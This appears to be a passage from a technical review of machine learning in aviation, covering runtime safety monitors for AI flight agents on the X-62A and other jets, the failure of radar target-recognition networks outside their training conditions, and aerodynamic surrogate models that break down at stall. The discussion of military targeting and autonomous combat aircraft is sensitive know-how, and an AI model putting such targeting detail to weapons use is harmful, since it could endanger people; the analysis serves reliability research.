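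Runtime assurance also reduces the amount of testing needed. If an agent comes close to a limit in one flight out of 10, and the monitor fails to save the aircraft in one out of 1,000 such cases, the aircraft is lost in one flight out of 10,000. Testing this directly would take 30,000 flights, but engineers can test the two parts separately. About 30 flights in which the agent stays clear of the limits would support the first figure, and 3,000 successful recoveries would support the second. Testers can provoke many recoveries in a single flight, and retraining the agent does not reset the count. This works only if the provoked cases are as difficult as those the agent would get into. For example, an agent might approach the floor upside down and at high speed, when the backup needs the most time.

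The monitor also does not respond to mistakes that stay within its limits. For example, the agent that closed in too aggressively could have done so without coming within 1,000 feet of its opponent.

### Guardrails that share control

Suddenly switching control from the pilot to a backup system can ruin a maneuver that needed only a small correction. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a system called Guardrails that gradually mixes the backup's commands with the pilot's. They tested it on the X-62A in September 2024 with a human pilot, although the method is also meant for AI agents.

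Guardrails simulates the backup maneuver, a level turn of 180 degrees, and finds the smallest margin *h* that the aircraft would have from the limit along the way. It then calculates the backup's share of control as

*λ* = e^(−*βh*),

where *β* sets how quickly the share grows. The command to the aircraft is (1 − *λ*) times the pilot's command plus *λ* times the backup's. When *h* is large, *λ* is close to zero and the pilot has full control. When *h* reaches zero, *λ* is 1 and the backup has full control.

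Suppose engineers choose *β* so that *λ* is a quarter at a margin of 200 feet and a half at 100 feet. The pilot pushes the nose down, commanding 0.4 g, while the backup commands 2 g. At 200 feet the aircraft receives a command of 0.8 g and still curves downward. At 100 feet it receives 1.2 g, which is more than the 1 g of level flight, and it starts to curve upward.

Over five flights and 14 test points, pilots deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. In one test, the floor was 18,700 feet and the ceiling was 22,700 feet, high enough that a failure would have been harmless. Guardrails kept the aircraft between the two, but the system began to intervene rather far from the floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down while the pilot tried to fly lower.

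Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate and have a mathematical proof that Guardrails keeps the aircraft within its limits. But the measured g-force exceeded its 4 g upper limit by fractions of a g. The proof applies to a simplified model of the aircraft, and the real aircraft responded to commands in a more complicated way. The ACAS Xu networks showed the same gap between a proof and a real machine. The excess was harmless here, and Singletary and colleagues suggest eliminating it with a larger margin or a better model.

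Fourteen successes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%. They are stronger evidence than 14 ordinary flights, however, because the pilots were trying to make the system fail. Avoiding nearby aircraft is still future work, and it is much harder because the backup would have to predict what another pilot will do, possibly with only a second or two left.

Civil regulators have not accepted runtime assurance as a complete answer. An FAA research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), assessed it together with *contingency management*, or planning what the aircraft should do when something goes wrong. The report covers work from September 2021 to September 2024 and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, along with more research on real-time monitoring and on how people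 work with these systems.

### Flights in 2025 and 2026

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, lists what the X-62A still lacked: real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents, and missions other than air combat. Later flights have made the most progress on sensors.

In May and June 2025 the Swedish company Saab flew a Gripen E fighter three times under the control of Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing. Centaur flew the aircraft in combat beyond visual range and told the pilot when to fire. In the last flight it used live sensor data to track a real Gripen D at varying distances, speeds and angles, sometimes without help from ground control (AIN, 2025). A safety pilot was ready to take over. Saab has since developed its own agents and flown them on the Gripen E in similar scenarios (Singsit, 2026,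 *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*).

The X-62A used live infrared data in April 2026. In eight flights, an agent intercepted a T-38 jet 27 times, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*.

Other agents have flown the X-62A to evade missiles simulated by test crews. The Aviationist (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin trained these agents on billions of simulated missions and tested them at more than 100 test points. The company also tested monitoring software that measures how closely an agent's behavior in the air matches its behavior in simulation. This software might reveal a faulty simulator before an agent reaches a limit. Aerospace America describes about half a dozen flights with at least five agents. The crew took over whenever an agent had dodged the missile, been hit, or exceeded its safety parameters.

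DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying an ordinary F-16 with an add-on kit that leaves the jet's core software unchanged. The pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch. DARPA plans to use a group of these aircraft to test several agents at once in combat beyond visual range. Its program manager acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about how far such agents can be trusted.

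All of these aircraft had a pilot aboard, but the Air Force also plans to fly uncrewed drones, called *collaborative combat aircraft*, alongside crewed fighters. Prototypes such as Anduril's YFQ-44A are already flying. The Aviationist describes their first tasks as fairly simple, such as taking off, patrolling between preset waypoints, releasing a weapon on command and landing. It expects later generations to evade missiles by themselves.

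A safety trip on the X-62A only has to stabilize the aircraft, because a trained pilot can then take over. On a drone, the backup has to keep the aircraft flying until a remote operator takes over, or land it if the radio link is lost. The Air Force began testing part of what this requires in a program that ran alongside the April 2026 intercepts. The program evaluated safety rules and extra computing hardware meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within the limits its operator sets.

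## Automatic target recognition: high test scores that do not hold under new conditions

*Automatic target recognition* software finds and identifies objects such as tanks and missile launchers in radar or camera images. Machine-learning models for this task have scored about 99% on the best-known public test for years, but their accuracy can fall below 25% when the location or viewing angle changes.

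Much of the public research uses *synthetic aperture radar*, in which a moving aircraft sends out radar pulses and a computer combines the echoes into an image. This method works at night and through clouds. A vehicle shows up as a cluster of bright points with a dark radar shadow behind it. The speckled ground around it is called *clutter*.

A recognizer first searches the image for possible targets and cuts out a small picture around each one. A neural network then scores the picture for every type of vehicle in its training data and converts the scores to probabilities that add up to 100%. The recognizer reports the type with the highest probability, and that probability is its *confidence*. Recognizers for camera images work the same way. An ordinary network of this kind has no "none of these" option, so it labels every object as one of the types in its training data.

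### Standard and extended conditions

The usual test is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of radar images that DARPA and the Air Force's research laboratory released in the 1990s. It covers ten military vehicles from all sides. Under *standard operating conditions*, researchers train a network on 3,671 images from a radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal and test it on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Under *extended operating conditions*, the test images differ more from the training images, for example because the angle is much steeper, the vehicle carries different equipment, or something hides part of it.

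Results from different papers are hard to compare because researchers have set up these tests in so many ways, as Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf noted in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020). In *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues tested several networks under the same nine conditions. The table shows results under five of those conditions for A-ConvNet, a classic network for this task, and HDANet, which Li, Yang and colleagues designed to ignore clutter.

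| Condition | Change from training to test | Vehicle types | A-ConvNet | HDANet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17 to 15 degrees | 10 | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Steeper angle | 17 to 30 degrees | 4 | 89.5% | 96.3% |
| Changed configuration | T-72 tanks with other fittings, such as fuel containers | 4 | 96.7% | 98.5% |
| Partial cover (simulated) | Random square near the vehicle blacked out | 10 | 74.8% | 86.5% |
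| New scene | One grassland to two others | 3 | 69.1% | 94.8% |

A-ConvNet performed well on the changed tanks. In the new scenes, its error rate was 16 times as high as under standard conditions, even though it had to distinguish only three target types and all the scenes were flat grassland. The partial-cover test is less realistic than the others because trees and buildings do not produce neat black squares in a radar image.

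Researchers in the MSTAR program knew of this kind of limit before deep learning. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) wrote in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* that methods relying on measured examples are confined to the situations those examples cover. They favored computer models that could predict how a vehicle would look in a new situation.

### Recognizing the grass

Networks may do badly in a new field because they have learned to recognize the old one. Researchers have suspected this for about as long as the standard test, MSTAR, has existed. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, cites work from 2004 and 2005 in which Schumacher and colleagues showed that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by using the background clutter.

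Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, blacked out the vehicle, its shadow or the clutter in the images used to test a trained network. Accuracy fell from 98% to 27% without the vehicle and to 33% without the clutter. These figures are hard to interpret because the network had never seen images with black areas and might have failed on them for that reason alone.

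Shaya avoided this problem by training new networks on images masked in the same way as the test images. A black square covered the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image, which left a frame of clutter 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on only these frames classified 73.3% of the images correctly, compared with 99.1% for whole images and 10% for guessing. The square was the same size in every image, so it could not reveal the vehicle's size. Shaya also adjusted the contrast using only the visible pixels and repeated each experiment three times. A much smaller network reached 61.8%, so the effect does not depend on one design.

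The tips of some shadows may have extended past the square into the frame, because at 15 degrees a radar shadow on flat ground is almost four times as long as the vehicle is tall. But a later experiment in new scenes makes it unlikely that shadows explain much of the result.

In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks that see the whole image rely on the clutter in it. They used *Shapley values*, which measure how much each part of the image adds to the score of the correct answer, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added. The clutter's share was between 27% and 50% in eight networks. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, relied on clutter the most.

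The standard test does not reveal this, because most of the public MSTAR images come from one location. Suppose a tank stood on tall, wet grass and a truck on short, dry grass, and an aircraft took radar images of both at 17 degrees and again at 15. A network that had learned only to tell the two patches of grass apart would pass the test, even though its developers had kept the test images separate from the training images, because both sets would show the same grass.

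The images fit this explanation, but the details of the MSTAR collection that might confirm it are not public. Each type of vehicle has a typical ratio of vehicle to clutter brightness, and these ratios are nearly the same in the training and test images. When Li, Yang and colleagues randomized the ratio, the networks used the clutter less, although the larger networks still used its texture. A better test uses images from places left out of training entirely, as *LARD 2.0* did with airports.

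### New scenes and new angles

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger benchmark with 40 types of civilian vehicle, four viewing angles and five kinds of scene. In its standard test, which mixes all the scenes, the best network was right 96.4% of the time. In another test, networks trained on open sandy and bare ground and were tested on vehicles in a city, a factory and woodland. HDANet did best of the ten networks but reached only 33.6%. It had reached 94.8% in the new MSTAR scenes, so its accuracy on a different field of grass was a poor guide to its accuracy in those settings.

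Shaya repeated the masking experiment on these images:

| What the network sees | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and its immediate surroundings | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Position of the blank square only | 6.9% | 5.2% |

Guessing would give 2.5%. The last row is a control for vehicle position, which might have helped identify the vehicles because they are not centered in this dataset. Position helps only slightly. The background helps a lot in familiar scenes but hardly at all in new ones. Shadow tips would probably have helped in both, so they can't explain much of the 75.6%.

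Removing most of the background raises accuracy in new scenes by eight points, which recovers only a small part of the 74 points lost when the scene changes. One reason may be that about two-thirds of the cropped image is still background, because the square kept around the vehicle is 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle fits in a box 45 pixels wide. The vehicle itself also looks different in a city or a wood, where buildings block some of the radar pulses and trees add reflections.

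Training on more radar images did not solve the problem. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 such images, matched an ordinary network on whole MSTAR images. But it scored six points higher on the clutter frames, so it had learned to rely more on the background.

The angle affects accuracy about as much as the scene does. Shaya held the amount of training data constant and found that accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Networks trained on a single angle reached 83% to 89% at that angle.

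### The Air Force test

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article, reports on a test of an experimental target recognizer that Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then an Air Force intelligence official, described in 2021. The recognizer first received data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time but, according to Simpson, was confident that it was right 90% of the time. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

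This fits the results on viewing angles, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change did the damage. The published account also omits most of what an engineer would want to know:

- the type of sensor and the design of the recognizer
- its accuracy before the change
- whether being right meant finding a missile or naming its type
- whether 90% was its average confidence or the share of answers it was sure about
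- the number of images

Testing on more images gives a more precise estimate of accuracy. If the recognizer got 5 out of 20 images right, its true accuracy could be from 9% to 49%. If it got 500 out of 2,000 right, the range would be 23% to 27%.

Military Times later wrote that the recognizer scored 25% "in real conditions", but Defense One's account does not mention a field test. Pentagon data on Maven, a military system that identifies objects in imagery, provide better evidence about fielded software. Military Times, citing a 2024 Bloomberg report, says Maven is about 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% accurate in conditions such as bad weather.

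### What false confidence does to an operator

A recognizer is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among all the answers it gives with confidence *c*, a share *c* should be correct:

P(correct | confidence = *c*) = *c*.

A recognizer can be inaccurate and still be calibrated. If Simpson's recognizer had reported 25% confidence, an operator would have known to ignore it.

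Suppose an operator sends every report with less than 80% confidence to an analyst and acts on the rest. The recognizer produces 100 reports, all with 90% confidence, so the operator expects about ten to be wrong. If only 25 are right, the operator acts on all 75 wrong reports, because the rule for sending reports to the analyst relies on the same inflated confidence scores.

A second source of information helps less than the operator thinks. Suppose another sensor gives a signal that is 11 times as likely for a missile launcher as for anything else. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so the operator multiplies by 11, gets 99 to 1, and believes there is a 1% chance of error. But the true odds were 1 to 3, and multiplying them by 11 gives 11 to 3, which is a 21% chance of error.

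Engineers can correct a recognizer's confidence scores by comparing them with how often the recognizer is right on labeled images. But the correction is based on those images, so it may fail in new conditions just as the recognizer does.

### When most objects are not targets

In the standard MSTAR test, every image contains one of the ten vehicles. A real search covers mostly cars, sheds and rocks. Let *b* be the share of objects that are targets, *d* the share of targets that the recognizer detects, and *f* the share of other objects that it mistakes for targets. The share of alarms that are false is

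*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *db*].

The table applies this to 10,000 objects and a recognizer that detects 90% of targets and raises a false alarm on 1% of everything else:

| Real targets | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 92% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 99% |

The recognizer is equally good in every row, but where targets are rare, almost all of its alarms are false. An operator who trusts them will mostly look at, or attack, the wrong things. A single accuracy figure such as Maven's is therefore little help in judging how far to trust an alarm.

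With ten real targets, reducing the share of alarms that are false to one in ten would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this means testing the recognizer on 30,000 non-target objects without a single false alarm. Those objects also have to resemble the ones in the area of operations, since a recognizer tested over farmland may raise many more false alarms over a scrapyard.

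### Simulated images

Simulation is attractive because it is hard to get images of a foreign army's missiles from every angle. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) trained networks entirely on simulated radar images and tested them on real ones from MSTAR. They took 3D models of the ten vehicles from the internet and used them to generate 21,600 images in about seven minutes on one graphics card.

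The simulated ground under the vehicles affected accuracy because radar pulses bounce between the vehicle and the ground before they return. Accuracy was 77.9% without these bounces, 79.4% with perfectly flat ground, and between 82.3% and 86.4% with each of nine kinds of rough ground. Mixing all nine in training and averaging five networks gave 87%. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) had already reached almost 88% by combining two simulators in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*.

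These figures are lower than the usual 99%, but they may be better evidence that a network recognizes vehicles. The 2026 study varied the background clutter at random during training, so its networks could not learn which vehicle stood on which patch of grass. However, the researchers chose one of the simulator's settings partly by its score on the MSTAR test images, which show little variety of ground.

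Older results show that accuracy depends heavily on how closely simulation matches reality. Networks trained on the SAMPLE dataset reached almost 95% accuracy on real images, but its creators had carefully matched the simulated vehicles to the real ones. In a slightly less favorable test, accuracy fell to 66%.

### Field data from the new setting

The most direct remedy is to collect real images in the new setting. On ATRNet-STAR, the best network reaches 96.4% when the training data includes all five scenes, compared with at most 33.6% when the city, factory and woodland are missing. This comparison exaggerates the benefit because the standard test splits the images at random. Nearly identical views of a vehicle can end up in both the training and test data, and the network can again use the background to identify the vehicle.

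Field data is also expensive. Eight people spent six months collecting the ATRNet-STAR images, and 14 others spent about four months labeling them. The vehicles in the images were rented and stayed where the team placed them.

Collecting images from a new angle for only some vehicle types can reduce accuracy on the others. Shaya trained networks on images of all 40 types at 15 degrees and tested them at 60 degrees, where accuracy was 22.4%. Shaya then included 60-degree images of 30 types in the training data, keeping the total amount of data the same. Accuracy at 60 degrees on the other ten types fell to 9.0%. The networks labeled 89.5% of those vehicles as one of the 30 types, compared with the 75% expected from guessing. They had apparently learned that any vehicle seen from 60 degrees must be one of those 30. Accuracy on the 30 types was 68.6%, so an engineer who tested only those would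 not notice the problem.

### Rejecting unknown objects

*Open-set recognition* lets a recognizer answer "unknown". *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of such methods, describes a common approach of rejecting any answer whose confidence is below a threshold. This assumes that unfamiliar objects produce low confidence. Simpson's recognizer reported high confidence under unfamiliar conditions, so an 80% threshold would probably have let most of its mistakes through.

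Other methods compare the network's internal values for an image with those that known objects produce. The survey reports that one of these methods rejected many misleading images, but that no training set can represent the full range of possible unknown objects. Monitors for unfamiliar runway images had a similar weakness, missing many errors and rejecting many correct results.

Shaya proposes a simpler rule for angles. The aircraft records the angle from which it takes each image, and its operators know which angles the training data covers for each type of vehicle. If the image's angle is far from those covered for a candidate type, the recognizer should pass the image to an analyst, regardless of its confidence. This rule would probably have flagged the near-vertical images in Simpson's test. It would not help with images taken from a familiar angle over unfamiliar ground, or with vehicles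 missing from the training data.

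## Aerodynamic prediction: learned models outside the flows they were trained on

Simulating the air around one aircraft design can take hours, and engineers may want to compare thousands of designs. They can instead train a surrogate model on finished simulations and use it to predict the results of new ones in seconds. These predictions are often accurate for flows like those in the training data and badly wrong for others, such as the flow over a stalled wing.

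The simulations are slow mainly because of turbulence, the swirling of air in eddies of many sizes. Calculating the eddies directly is accurate but takes too much computation for most work on full-sized aircraft, so engineers usually simulate only the average flow and approximate the eddies' effect on it with a set of formulas called a *turbulence model*. *Generalizable turbulence closures across bluff-body shapes by PINN-based solver-agnostic training* (2026) attributes the accuracy of such simulations almost entirely to the turbulence model. Rumsey and Coleman (2022), in *NASA Symposium on Turbulence Modeling*, explain that turbulence models are often very accurate while the air follows the surface, but have often failed where the air *separates* (breaks away) from it.

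A *learned turbulence model* replaces or corrects only these formulas. The simulation still solves the equations for the average flow, so it still conserves mass and momentum. A surrogate replaces the whole simulation with a network that takes the shape, speed and angle as inputs and outputs velocities and pressures. The surrogate is much faster, but its output isn't guaranteed to satisfy the equations.

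*AeroZoo* (Sharpe, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) divides a surrogate model's error into four parts: the equations differ from reality, the simulation solves them imperfectly, the surrogate deviates from the simulation on flows like those it was trained on, and it deviates further on unfamiliar flows. A surrogate that reproduces its simulations perfectly still has the first two errors, so comparing it with simulations does not validate it for real aircraft.

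### A straight line through stall

Even a model with one input can fail this way. A wing's *lift coefficient* is its lift divided by its area and by the dynamic pressure of the oncoming air, which makes wings of different sizes comparable. For a thin symmetrical airfoil (wing cross-section) at an angle *α* to the air, classical theory gives

*C* = 2π*α*,

with *α* in radians, or about 0.11 per degree.

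Sheldahl and Klimas (1981), in *Aerodynamic Characteristics of Seven Symmetrical Airfoil Sections Through 180-Degree Angle of Attack*, list lift coefficients for a common symmetrical airfoil, the NACA 0012. Suppose an engineer fits a straight line through zero to their values at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 degrees, and tests it on those at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 degrees. The slope is 0.109 per degree, within 1% of the theory, and every test prediction is about 1% too low. A common score for such a fit is

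*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average).

A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The line scores 0.9995.

| Angle (degrees) | Fitted line | Listed value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 1.31 | 1.21 |
| 14 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| 16 | 1.74 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 2.18 | 0.73 |

At 20 degrees, the line predicts three times the listed lift. Its *R*² for the six whole-degree angles from 15 to 20 is −79. The airfoil has stalled, meaning the air has separated from its upper surface, but the theory assumes the air stays attached. More data from below 10 degrees would not have revealed this.

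The list combines wind-tunnel measurements with calculated values. The value at 20 degrees is probably calculated, because it changes with the Reynolds number while the entries from 30 degrees up do not. But measurements also rule out a lift coefficient of 2.2. Critzos, Heyson and Boswinkle (1955), in *Aerodynamic Characteristics of NACA 0012 Airfoil Section at Angles of Attack*, tested the airfoil at all angles under similar conditions. The lift coefficient peaked at 1.35 at about 14 degrees, with a second peak of 1.15 at 45 degrees, so the line's prediction of 2.2 is about 60% higher than the highest value they measured.

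They also found that lift just beyond stall depended on whether the angle of attack was increasing or decreasing, and that roughening the surface reduced the maximum lift coefficient to 1.07. A model whose only input is the angle of attack cannot reproduce either effect. NASA warns in its Turbulence Modeling Resource that near maximum lift the flow is no longer the same all along the wing, which complicates measurements there.

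### The numbers that mark a flow regime

Engineers describe flow conditions with numbers that have no units. The *Reynolds number* compares the air's inertia with its viscosity:

Re = *UL*/*ν*,

where *U* is the speed, *L* is a length such as the front-to-back width of the wing, and *ν* is the viscosity of the air divided by its density, about 0.000015 square meters per second near sea level. A drone with a wing 0.2 meters wide, flying at 15 meters per second, has a Reynolds number of 200,000. For a light aircraft with a 1.5-meter wing at 50 meters per second, it is 5 million.

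The Reynolds number affects the angle at which a wing stalls. In Sheldahl and Klimas's list, the lift coefficient peaks at 1.07 at an angle of attack of 11 degrees when the Reynolds number is 700,000, and at 1.42 at 15 degrees when it is 10 million. The table above uses a Reynolds number of 2 million.

The *Mach number* is the speed divided by the speed of sound. As it approaches 1, shock waves form on the wing and can make the air separate from it. The angle of attack is the third number. If two wings have the same shape and all three numbers match, the flows around them are alike even if one wing is ten times as large, provided that surface roughness, nearby walls and turbulence in the oncoming air also match. A surrogate's range of validity should therefore list these numbers and conditions, since a range of speeds in knots is of little use without the size of the wing.

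### NASA's test of learned turbulence models

In July 2022 NASA gathered more than 80 specialists to discuss turbulence models and compare learned ones. Published models had usually improved only flows very similar to their training data, so the organizers required each entrant to use the same model for five different flows. Seven groups submitted results, including one model that people had tuned by hand. Rumsey and Coleman describe how they did:

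- **Flat plate and straight channel.** Most entries reproduced the well-known pattern of air speed near a wall, but some did not.
- **Jet.** Four came fairly close to the measured speed far downstream, but only two did so where the jet begins to slow down. A few predictions had unphysical kinks.
- **Hump on a wall.** Air separates behind the hump and then reattaches. Standard models predict reattachment too far downstream. Five entries moved it upstream, generally closer to the measured position, but in two cases it came much too early.
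- **NACA 0012 airfoil.** Five entries produced reasonable lift curves, though they tended to predict too much lift near the maximum. At 18 degrees, a standard model has the air separating 62% of the way back along the upper surface. The entries ranged from 26% to no separation at all, and nobody had measurements to show which was right.

The hump results show that learning from data can improve predictions of separated flow. The failures on the flat plate are more worrying, because standard models already handle that flow well. Some of the entries that did best on one flow did worse on others, so an engineer could not have chosen the best entry for one flow and used it for all of them. Rumsey and Coleman wanted new models to "do no harm" to basic flows like the flat plate, and suggested that returning to a standard model would probably be better than extrapolating from data. They concluded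 that machine learning had not yet given engineers a usable general model.

In *The Closure Challenge*, McConkey, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) have since set up a permanent public test with eight flows: four over hills, three through ducts, and one over the NASA hump. The score is the average error in velocity as a share of the average speed. The first three entries scored 6.0%, 6.2% and 7.8%. The leaderboard has no score for a standard turbulence model, so it does not show how much the learned models improve on one. The test also omits the flat plate and the airfoil, so a model could rank first and still make predictions worse for those cases.

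### Surrogates on new shapes, speeds and stalled wings

*Residual-Guided Multi-Step Conditional Generation for Fast Airfoil Flow Field Prediction* (2026) points out that most tests of surrogates avoid unfamiliar flows. Even tests outside the training range can go only slightly beyond it. In a benchmark used by *PANO* (2026), the training data covers angles of attack from −2.5 to 12.5 degrees, and the test goes no higher than 15. At similar Reynolds numbers, the NACA 0012 reaches its maximum lift at about 14 degrees, so a surrogate could pass this test with almost no exposure to stalled flow.

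*DD-RNO* (2026) reports that a new airfoil surrogate had 12 to 17 times lower squared error in velocity than the best older models under conditions like those in the training data. Its error was 11 to 23 times lower than theirs at Reynolds numbers outside the training data, but only three to four times lower at angles outside it.

*HiLiftAeroML* (2026) provides 1,800 detailed simulations of an airliner model with its flaps extended, covering 180 variants at ten angles of attack. Surrogates were nearly as accurate as usual when the flaps extended further than in training. For new angles of attack and for stall, their *R*² for lift was negative, meaning they did worse than always predicting the average lift.

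Sharpe and colleagues tested surrogates on simulations of cars, aircraft and other objects in different enclosures, such as open air, a tunnel or a box with two air inlets. The best surrogate, ISLA, had an average velocity error of 8.2% of the inlet speed under familiar conditions. Assuming the same velocity everywhere gives an error of 44%. They then left some kinds of flow out of the training data and measured how much the error grew on the same test cases:

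| Left out of training | Change in ISLA's error | Change in GeoTransolver's error |
|---|---|---|
| One family of shapes | None or slightly lower | × 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Reynolds numbers of 1 million and above | × 1.8 | × 1.3 |
| Types of enclosure or air inlet | × 3.8 to 8.4 | × 2.4 to 5.9 |

New shapes hardly affected the accuracy of either surrogate, but in unfamiliar enclosures both predicted the flow less accurately than simply assuming it was uniform. Surroundings can change a flow greatly. In one example, adding a second inlet raised the force coefficient on the same car from 0.026 to 0.55. An aircraft surrogate might have similar trouble near the ground or in a wind tunnel if its training data covered only open air. The benchmark excludes the quarter of the simulations whose average flow had not settled, so it provides little evidence of how the surrogates perform in very unsteady flow.

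Two other studies tested new shapes. *Airfoil2Vec* (2026) reports velocity errors below 4.3% on five airfoils from families absent from the training data, with the largest errors near separation. *Geometric Generalization of Neural Operators from a Kernel Integral Perspective* (2026) reports an average error of 6.4% for a surrogate trained on cars and aircraft, but much larger errors on some unusual shapes.

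Some researchers hope that *foundation models*, large networks trained on many kinds of flow, will cope better with new conditions. In *Modeling Fluid Dynamics with Physics Pre-trained Operator Learning* (2025), the error of such a model rose from 0.30 to 0.44 as the Reynolds number moved further from the training data. Ten simulations from the new conditions improved the model. In *Striding Across Reynolds Numbers* (2026), a method that finds similar stored flows and reuses what happened next did better than a trained network after a tenfold change in Reynolds number, but it lost this advantage at a Reynolds number of 100,000.

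The best evidence for foundation models comes from outside aerodynamics. *Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence* (2026) describes a model of the mixing that occurs when a heavy fluid lies on top of a lighter one. Trained only on simulations, the model predicted a late growth rate within the range measured in laboratories. It transferred successfully from simulation to experiment, but this does not show that such a model can predict stall.

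### Speed-ups against a fair rival

Speed is the main reason to use a surrogate, so it matters whether the claimed speed-ups are real. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every article that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluids and compared its speed with that of a standard method. They found 82, of which 76 claimed to beat the standard method. They checked these against two rules:

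- **Equal accuracy or equal running time.** A standard solver also gets faster when it is allowed to be less accurate.
- **An efficient rival.** The standard method must be a good one for the problem.

Sixty of the 76 articles, or 79%, broke at least one rule. Two more may have done so, and 14 made a fair comparison.

Suppose a surrogate is 1,000 times faster than the simulation that produced its training data, but less accurate. In a two-dimensional simulation, doubling the grid spacing in each direction leaves a quarter of the cells and usually allows time steps twice as long, so the simulation runs about eight times faster. Doubling the spacing again makes it about 64 times faster than the original. If this coarser simulation is as accurate as the surrogate, the surrogate's fair speed-up is 1,000/64, or about 16.

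McGreivy and Hakim repeated comparisons from ten articles with stronger rivals, and in seven cases the standard method won. Some of the results were:

| Problem | Claimed for machine learning | Against a stronger rival |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional flow | Up to 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Substance carried along by a flow | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
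| Poisson equation, used to calculate pressure | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

They also found signs of selective reporting. Of the 232 abstracts in a random sample that mentioned positive or negative results, 95% mentioned only positive results and none mentioned only negative ones. They also looked at 60 articles on *physics-informed neural networks*, which are generally slower than standard solvers at such problems. Only 12% of these articles reported the difference in speed anywhere, whereas 80% of the 76 articles claiming to outperform a standard solver made that claim in the abstract.

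The 79% does not apply directly to aircraft surrogates, because the review excluded simulations of averaged turbulence and ended in April 2023. The ten repeated comparisons also came mostly from well-known articles on simple problems. But the first rule is just as relevant to aircraft. ISLA's error is about six times the change that Sharpe and colleagues saw when they refined the simulation grid, so a fair comparison would use a much coarser simulation than the one ISLA was trained on.

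Training data also costs time. A surrogate that needs 1,800 new simulations saves nothing until it has replaced more than 1,800 others.

### Marking where a surrogate is valid

The simplest way to detect that a surrogate has left its range of validity is to measure how far a new input is from the training data. Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries*, calculated how far each new airfoil was from the five most similar training airfoils. They divided this distance by a limit that 99% of the training airfoils stay within, so a result above 1 means the shape is unusual. Their test airfoils came from automatic design optimization, which often produces new shapes, and 99.6% of them scored above 1.

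But distance from the training data does not reliably indicate the size of the error. The fitted line is 8% too high at 12 degrees and 31% too high at 14, a small change in angle. By contrast, Sharpe and colleagues found that whole families of new shapes hardly increased the error. A distance based on shape alone also misses a change in Reynolds number or a second air inlet.

Another method is to train several networks from different random starting points and treat a wide spread in their predictions as a warning. The members of such an *ensemble* can all be wrong together, as the three runway networks were. For example, lines fitted to different groups of the low-angle points predict lift coefficients between about 2.17 and 2.20 at 20 degrees, a spread of only 0.03, but the error is about 1.45.

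A *Gaussian process* predicts a value together with its uncertainty, assuming that nearby inputs have similar outputs. With one exact training point at distance *d*, a common version gives an uncertainty of

*s* √(1 − e^(−*d*²/*ℓ*²)),

where *s* is the uncertainty far from any data and *ℓ* sets how slowly the output varies. Suppose the training point is at 10 degrees and the engineer asks about 20. If *ℓ* is 5 degrees, the uncertainty is 99% of *s*. If *ℓ* is 50 degrees, it is only 20%. Engineers usually estimate *ℓ* from the training data, and data from below stall varies so smoothly that it suggests a large *ℓ*. The Gaussian process may then be confident just where the lift collapses.

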